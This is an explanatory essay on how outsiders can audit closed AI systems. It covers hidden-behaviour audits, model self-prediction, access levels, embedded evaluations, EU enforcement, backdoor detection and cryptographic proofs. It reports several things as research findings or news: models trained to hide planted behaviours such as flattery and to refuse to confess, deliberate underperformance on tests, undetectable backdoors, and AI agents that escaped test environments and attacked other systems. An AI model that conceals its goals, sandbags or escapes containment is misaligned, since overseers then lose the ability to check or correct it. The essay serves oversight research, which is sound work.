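Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool.

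| Tool | How often the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text (black-box) | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages (black-box) | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer (black-box) | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In the three best conditions, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same black-box methods did no better than ordinary chat. The honesty adjustment did badly partly because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

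Other white-box tools were more useful, but only on some models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had instilled the behaviour with invented documents and used the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse than with chat alone.

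One behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to AI governance. But with either of two black-box tools in the table, the agent found it in 15 of 16. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found this in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by making the model write the user's messages, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this second behaviour.

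These results don't mean that an ordinary customer can audit a model as well as someone with the weights. A chat product usually won't let customers make the model continue plain text or write the user's part, but anyone with the weights can do both. A customer's result would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

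All of these behaviours were planted, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function randomNum(max, min), and it got the range of the function's results wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, which doesn't change what the code does, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names max and min had apparently caused the mistake.

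The researchers collected many such cases and used them to test three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and the tool that writes descriptions in sentences. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for both main models they studied, and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

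Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, however, the cause was in the prompt. The tools could show that the model was processing the parameter names and the range, but they hardly ever showed that one affected the other. The sentence-writing tool explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where a change to the prompt mattered.

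The test didn't cover everything that access to the weights allows. The predictor could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The researchers also didn't trace the connections between units, which might show causes that the activations alone don't. These particular questions are easiest to answer by changing the prompt and running the model again, which needs only black-box access. Interpretability tools would be more valuable where no such check exists, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. But the tools failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on them in those cases.

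Better tools may not remove every limit. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains cryptographers' proof that someone can plant behaviour in some kinds of model so that no efficient test can detect it, even with all the weights. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

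An auditor could also ask the model what it would do. This would be especially useful if models had information about themselves that outsiders can't get from observing their behavior.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models about imaginary situations. For example, they might ask a model what the second letter of its completion would be if it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

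Models predicted their own behaviour badly at first, so the researchers trained them on up to 30,000 examples of it. They also trained a different model on the same examples to see whether it would do as well. On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, and training on more examples didn't close the gap between predicting oneself and predicting another model.

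The researchers then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without including any questions about the model itself. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't simply repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then picks the second letter. If so, it predicts its own behavior by running itself, which an outsider without the weights can't do. This would also explain where the method failed. The models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review would be positive, presumably because they couldn't work through that much text before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give up a correct answer when a user asked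 "Are you sure?" Llama got 74.5% of these predictions right about itself, and GPT-4o got 76.5% right about Llama.

Later work has questioned how special the advantage is. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 models with public weights about grammar and likely next words, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from a very similar model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model having its own learned concepts. It doesn't take Binder's result as evidence that models are aware of their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly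 point out that a model can simulate its own answer without any separate ability to monitor itself.

For someone who only wants accurate predictions, it doesn't matter much whether this counts as introspection. It matters more whether the advantage extends to behaviour that people care about, and studies disagree on this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour better than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. A survey of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed.

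The most discouraging results come from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which used nine tests of behaviour, including giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules while using tools. Models predicted how often they would do these things in various situations, and each set of predictions was scored by its correlation with what the models actually did, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models scored 0.04 when given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when shown the exact test questions. When the same models saw the same questions and predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, their answers matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Averaging how other models had behaved gave a better prediction, at 0.53.

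The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points. Training a model on records of its own behaviour slightly improved its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described an earlier version of the model.

These results are compatible with Binder's, because a model can work out one word of its answer in advance much more easily than it can estimate how often it will break a rule over a long series of actions. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who can ask a model what it would do in such a situation can put it there and find out. Self-prediction would be most useful for situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. Those are mostly long and complicated, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models know little about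 themselves in particular in such situations.

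## How can claims about a closed AI system be checked?

The evidence an outsider needs depends on what the owner claims about the system. The table covers five claims a company might make about an AI model. X stands for any behaviour, such as helping someone break into a computer.

| Claim | What counts against it | What supports it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It can do X" | Repeated failure despite serious attempts to bring X out | One success on a task the tester chose | Black-box, plus further training to test a claim that it can't |
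| "It never does X" | One example | Many clean tests, failed attacks that use the weights, records of real use | Black-box to refute, much more to support |
| "We did not train it to do X" | Training data or rewards that encourage X | A search of complete training records | Outside-the-box |
| "The reason for this decision was Y" | The same decision after Y is taken away | A different decision when only Y changes | The ability to rerun the same version |
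| "This is the model you are using" | Answers the named model would hardly ever give | Matching answers, or a fingerprint from the machine that gave them | Black-box and a reference copy, or access to the server |

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a model may have abilities it doesn't show. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives may still know the answers. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to fine-tune a model, which means training a copy a little further, because this can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

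Testers who have a model's weights can check the claim that it never does X by using them to search for an input that makes it do X, instead of guessing. Their software calculates which small change to the prompt would make a bad answer slightly more likely, makes that change, and repeats. Casper and colleagues argue that such attacks find unusual failures more reliably than black-box methods. If the model withstands them, the claim has stronger support than black-box tests could give it, but it still isn't proven.

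Outputs can't show what a developer did in training. A model may flatter users because the developer rewarded flattery or because it learned to from internet text. In the game with a hidden objective, the winning teams found some of their best evidence in the training data. But finding no trace of a practice in the training records only helps if the records are complete, and the developer is the one who supplies them.

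Claims about a system's reasons are harder to check. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan and the lender says the reason was a missed payment. An outsider can delete the missed payment from the application and run the model again. If the model now approves the loan, the missed payment made the difference. If it still refuses, the lender may be wrong, or the applicant's income may also be too low, and either problem alone would have led to a refusal. The outsider can usually find out which explanation is right by testing more combinations of changes.

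### How much access is enough?

Two papers from 2024 seem to disagree about black-box access to AI systems. Casper and colleagues say it is insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say it is the minimum that every auditor should get.

Cen and Alur mainly argue that a system's answers are definitely evidence about that system. A training record shows what the developer did, but someone still has to find out how the finished product behaves. Black-box tests are also fairly easy to repeat, can cover situations that haven't arisen yet, and still work after the developer changes the underlying technology. They don't require the owner to reveal its code or data.

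But the paper also says that black-box audits can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that they may not give an injured person enough evidence for a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box tester can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without correcting the underlying fault.

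Both papers accept that auditors need black-box access and that some questions require more, but they differ on how much more. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to everything that went into training, because an audit that has to cover many systems can't be tailored to each one. Their argument seems right for New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring software, which many employers need and which answer a narrow statistical question. It seems much less convincing for a handful of frontier models, where one missed fault could affect millions of people and a tailored audit is affordable.

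Google took a stronger position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, since a neural network's source code doesn't specify most of its behaviour, but that is a reason to let auditors see the weights and training records as well.

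Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, which requires deciding in advance who has to prove what. Suppose the law allows a system to fail on 1% of requests, and an auditor finds 9 failures in 500 tests, or 1.8%. If the law presumes that the system complies, the auditor has to show otherwise. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce 9 or more failures in about 7% of such audits, so the company passes by the usual 5% standard. If the company instead has to show that its failure rate is below 1%, it clearly hasn't. The verdict depends on the presumption, just as verdicts on subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls depended on whether the court presumed that Horizon worked.

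"Black-box" and "white-box" leave out a lot of what an auditor needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. Two groups of outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels:

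- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It might do for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. It might suit a release that is clearly more capable than the last one.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

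The levels are meant to give companies and regulators a common vocabulary. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are supposed to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define that term. Charnock and colleagues think their levels match the standards mentioned in the code.

### Why owners withhold access

Owners worry most about theft. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. Even partial access can leak secrets. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary paid service to recover one entire layer from each of two small models for under $20. An evaluator who works for several companies may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

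Some of the risks come from what evaluators need. A version of a model with its refusals removed helps them find out what the model can do, but it can also be used for a cyberattack. Knowing how the safety filters work helps people get round them. Owners of other systems worry that users will exploit a rule once it is published. If a bank announced that it checks every transfer above £5,000, thieves would keep their transfers below that amount.

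These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to refuse a supervised inspector. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the weights stay on the owner's computers and auditors send in whatever analysis they want to run. They say this allows every white-box technique except copying the weights. For documents, Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, such as reading rooms on the owner's premises, escorts, temporary accounts and a record of every file an auditor opens. Confidentiality agreements make a leak expensive for whoever is responsible.

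Supervising visitors takes staff time, and no safeguard is perfect. Still, a company already trusts many of its own employees with this material, so it has to explain why a few vetted outsiders would be much more dangerous.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, after the attack was disclosed, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" too.

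Ten days later, OpenAI had named no partners and set no terms, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. At about the same time, GovAI, an AI policy research institute, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

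- Apollo Research is to have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is to spend six weeks from early December judging how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
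- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring records, technical documents and copies of models saved at different stages of training. Outsiders usually get far less. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it send prompts to the model, including a version without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

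Apollo's publication terms are better. It plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the deal.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has only the engineer's word and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from careless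 remarks by people who may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over what Apollo publishes when an employee is the only source.

Transluce agreed to tighter limits, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access. However, Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its uncut findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

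Critics made the same point about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where much of a company's daily discussion takes place. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees on a pre-approved list. If any other employee approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

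OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. That is hard to dispute, because an employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

### Apollo's complaint

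By early December Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had taken the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes this and the reply from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Chen called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

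Both statements could be accurate, since Chen was describing initial access and Meinke the full scope. Whether they conflict depends largely on what OpenAI would have allowed later. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

One can work out what the narrower scope would allow from the claims Apollo set out to test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that it thinks any developer must be able to make with confidence. They use "subversion" to mean a model undermining the methods people use to align or control it:

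1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it while the company was using models internally.
4. People would detect reasoning that led to it.

An assessor who sees one part of one model's training could refute the first claim by finding a reward for subversion, but finding none would not support the claim, because the reward could be in another part. Training records can't settle the third claim because it is about internal use. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly concluded that the access was insufficient to assess the claims within Apollo's remit.

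Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building such assessments around a developer's specific safety claims. This dispute is a good reason to do so. The phrase "employee-like access" doesn't specify which records the assessor will see, but with specific claims, the two sides could agree in advance on the evidence each one requires.

### When the evidence is redacted

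Readers of an assessment may see less of the evidence than the assessor did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is an extreme case. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

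That reason is plausible, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research may well help its competitors. But without that evidence, readers can't check the estimate. They can't see whether another measure would have given a different answer, or how much METR's conclusion depends on a few striking results.

Readers can still draw some conclusions, because METR knows the field, saw the evidence and put its name to a number. The redactions evidently didn't stop it from publishing criticism, since it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This is only partial confirmation, because the company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current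 models.

A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's reasoning without anyone publishing the evidence. At present this would need Anthropic's consent.

### What the European Commission can demand

A regulator may be able to check a company's claims without its consent. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. It can demand documents and information, and if these aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, or if a model may pose a risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets the Commission request access to the model through the company's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

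The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also restrict the sale of a model. These powers are much stronger than an invitation to inspect, which the company can narrow later. But they don't guarantee a good evaluation, because inspectors still need the skill and time to use what they receive.

It is less clear whether the powers cover a model that a company is still testing internally, because the Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, but that some lawyers argue the exemption puts such tests outside the law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both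 companies as soon as that month.

### Is the inspected system the one running?

An inspector may examine one program while customers use another. People who read X's published code had this problem. Even an honest engineer can publish clean source code and unknowingly run a program with a back door, as Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

The trick uses the compiler, which translates source code for the processor:

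1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this.
2. Add another change. Whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. Compile the altered source code once and install the result. Then delete both changes from the source code.

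The source code of the password program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still inserts the back door whenever it compiles the password program, and both tricks whenever it compiles a new compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code will protect someone who has to trust the tools that process it.

David A. Wheeler later developed a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with this second compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, this should produce an exact copy of it. Any difference needs an explanation. The check fails only if both compilers contain the same trick, which is unlikely when different people wrote them.

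Rebuilding a program to check it against the official version works only if the same source code always produces the same file. Often it doesn't, because compilers insert details such as the date. Projects such as the Linux distribution Debian have therefore worked for years on reproducible builds, which remove these accidental differences so that anyone can make the comparison. In 2024 someone put a back door into xz, a widely used compression tool. The script that activated it was in the official download but missing from the public code, so comparing the two would have revealed it.

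Outsiders can't rebuild a large neural network in this way. They would need the training data and enormous computing power, and even then rounding differences would probably give them slightly different weights. An inspector can instead record a fingerprint of the weights. The standard method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different result. If the inspector later computes the same fingerprint from the file on the company's server, the file hasn't changed.

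But the server might have the right file on its disk and use a different one. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which gives better evidence. The inspector then has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### Which model is answering?

A customer who can't inspect the server can test whether a service runs the model it advertises by comparing its answers with those of a known copy. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because the reply is only another output. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a better test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They ran four of Meta's Llama models from the public weights, collected several answers to each prompt, and compared them with answers from commercial services that offered the models under the same names.

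Both sets of answers vary from one run to the next, so the test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two. It then repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new sets. If the original sets differ more than nearly all the shuffled ones do, the service is probably not running the model in the same way. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. It found a difference for 11 of the 31 services tested.

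The 11 services were not necessarily cheating. Providers often round the weights to fewer digits to make a model run faster, and a customer might not mind. But the customer is then using a slightly different model from the one outsiders evaluated.

The test needs a trustworthy reference copy, which customers don't have for a model with secret weights. They can save its answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with its answers to the same prompts a month later. This can reveal that something has changed, but not which version passed an audit. Will Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on text also work poorly when the substitute is very similar to the original model, or when the provider uses it for only some requests. An auditor who sees the model's probabilities for each word can detect substitutes more reliably.

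### Committing to a secret rule

All these methods require the owner to disclose something. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to show that an organisation applied a fixed rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. They wanted to prevent officials from changing the rule for a person they dislike or inventing one afterwards to justify a decision.

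The first step is a commitment, the digital counterpart of putting the rule in a sealed envelope and handing it over before making any decisions. Nobody can read the rule, and the owner can't swap it. Suppose a court's risk tool multiplies two facts about a defendant by secret weights, 2 and 1, and adds the results. A defendant with the facts 3 and 2 scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. In a toy version of a real scheme, everyone works with remainders after division by 23:

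1. The owner picks a random number for each weight, here 5 and 2. For the weight 2, it calculates 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> = 972, which leaves the remainder 6. For the weight 1, it calculates 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> = 18. It publishes 6 and 18 before it scores anyone.
2. The defendant raises each published number to the power of the matching fact and multiplies the results. 6<sup>3</sup> × 18<sup>2</sup> is 69,984, which leaves the remainder 18.
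3. The owner tells the defendant the score, 8, and the combined random number, 5 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 19.
4. The defendant calculates 2<sup>8</sup> × 3<sup>19</sup>, which also leaves the remainder 18. The score therefore matches the weights in the envelope.

This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the defendant has done the tool's calculation on the sealed weights. No one can learn anything about the weight from the published 6, because every weight from 0 to 10 produces 6 when combined with some random number.

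With a divisor as small as 23, the owner could cheat by claiming that the score was 9 and giving 1 as the combined random number, because 2<sup>9</sup> × 3<sup>1</sup> = 1,536 also leaves the remainder 18. Real schemes can use a divisor hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a false answer. As with ciphers, though, nobody has proved that there isn't one.

### Proving the result without showing the score

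The toy scheme still leaks. Two defendants who compared their facts and scores could usually work out both weights with school algebra. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It could convince the defendant that the score was above the limit for "high risk", say 5, and reveal nothing else about the score or the weights. One common way of building such a proof goes roughly like this:

1. The owner rewrites the whole calculation, including the comparison with 5, as a list of small equations such as a × b = c.
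2. Its computer does the calculation and commits to every intermediate value.
3. Software combines all the equations into a single claim that two polynomials are the same. (A polynomial is an expression such as 3x<sup>2</sup> + 2x + 1.) If any of the equations is false, the two polynomials differ.
4. The person checking picks a random number for x. The owner has to show that both polynomials, built from the values it committed to, give the same result there.
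5. The owner has mixed extra random numbers into the polynomials, so the results at that one point reveal nothing about the secret values.

A single random check is enough because two different polynomials have the same value for very few choices of x. If their highest power is a million, they can match for at most a million choices. When x is picked from about 10<sup>77</sup> possible numbers, a false claim has about a one in 10<sup>71</sup> chance of passing. In practice, software usually calculates x from the commitments in a way the owner can't control. The owner can then publish the proof once for anybody to check.

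In the system Kroll and colleagues describe, an agency would publish a commitment to its rule in advance, then publish another commitment and a proof with each decision. For decisions that involve chance, such as the US visa lottery, it would also commit to its random numbers, so that it couldn't repeat the draw until it got the winners it wanted. A court could later order the agency to reveal what it had committed to.

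The proof covers only what the equations contain. An unfair rule passes if the agency applies it to everyone. A false answer on a questionnaire, like the one Glenn Rodríguez found in his COMPAS assessment, also passes, although the person being assessed can check the facts that were entered. For a neural network, the rule is the list of weights, so the proof would show that these weights produced this answer. That would confirm which model the customer is using but wouldn't explain the answer.

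### What a proof costs for a large model

A modern computer can produce a proof for a formula with six inputs in a moment, but a language model is much harder because the proof has to cover billions of multiplications. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a full pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary pass takes a good graphics processor about a second or less, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long or more. Methods have since improved, but Charnock and colleagues still thought in January 2026 that these tools would probably have to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them for large-scale computations.

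A company could commit to its weights and to all of a day's answers, and then prove only those that an outsider picks at random. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. At 15 minutes per proof, that sample would take 75 hours of computing, which is feasible for a model of that size. Proofs for the largest commercial models would take much longer, and the check would very probably miss a substitution made for a single customer.
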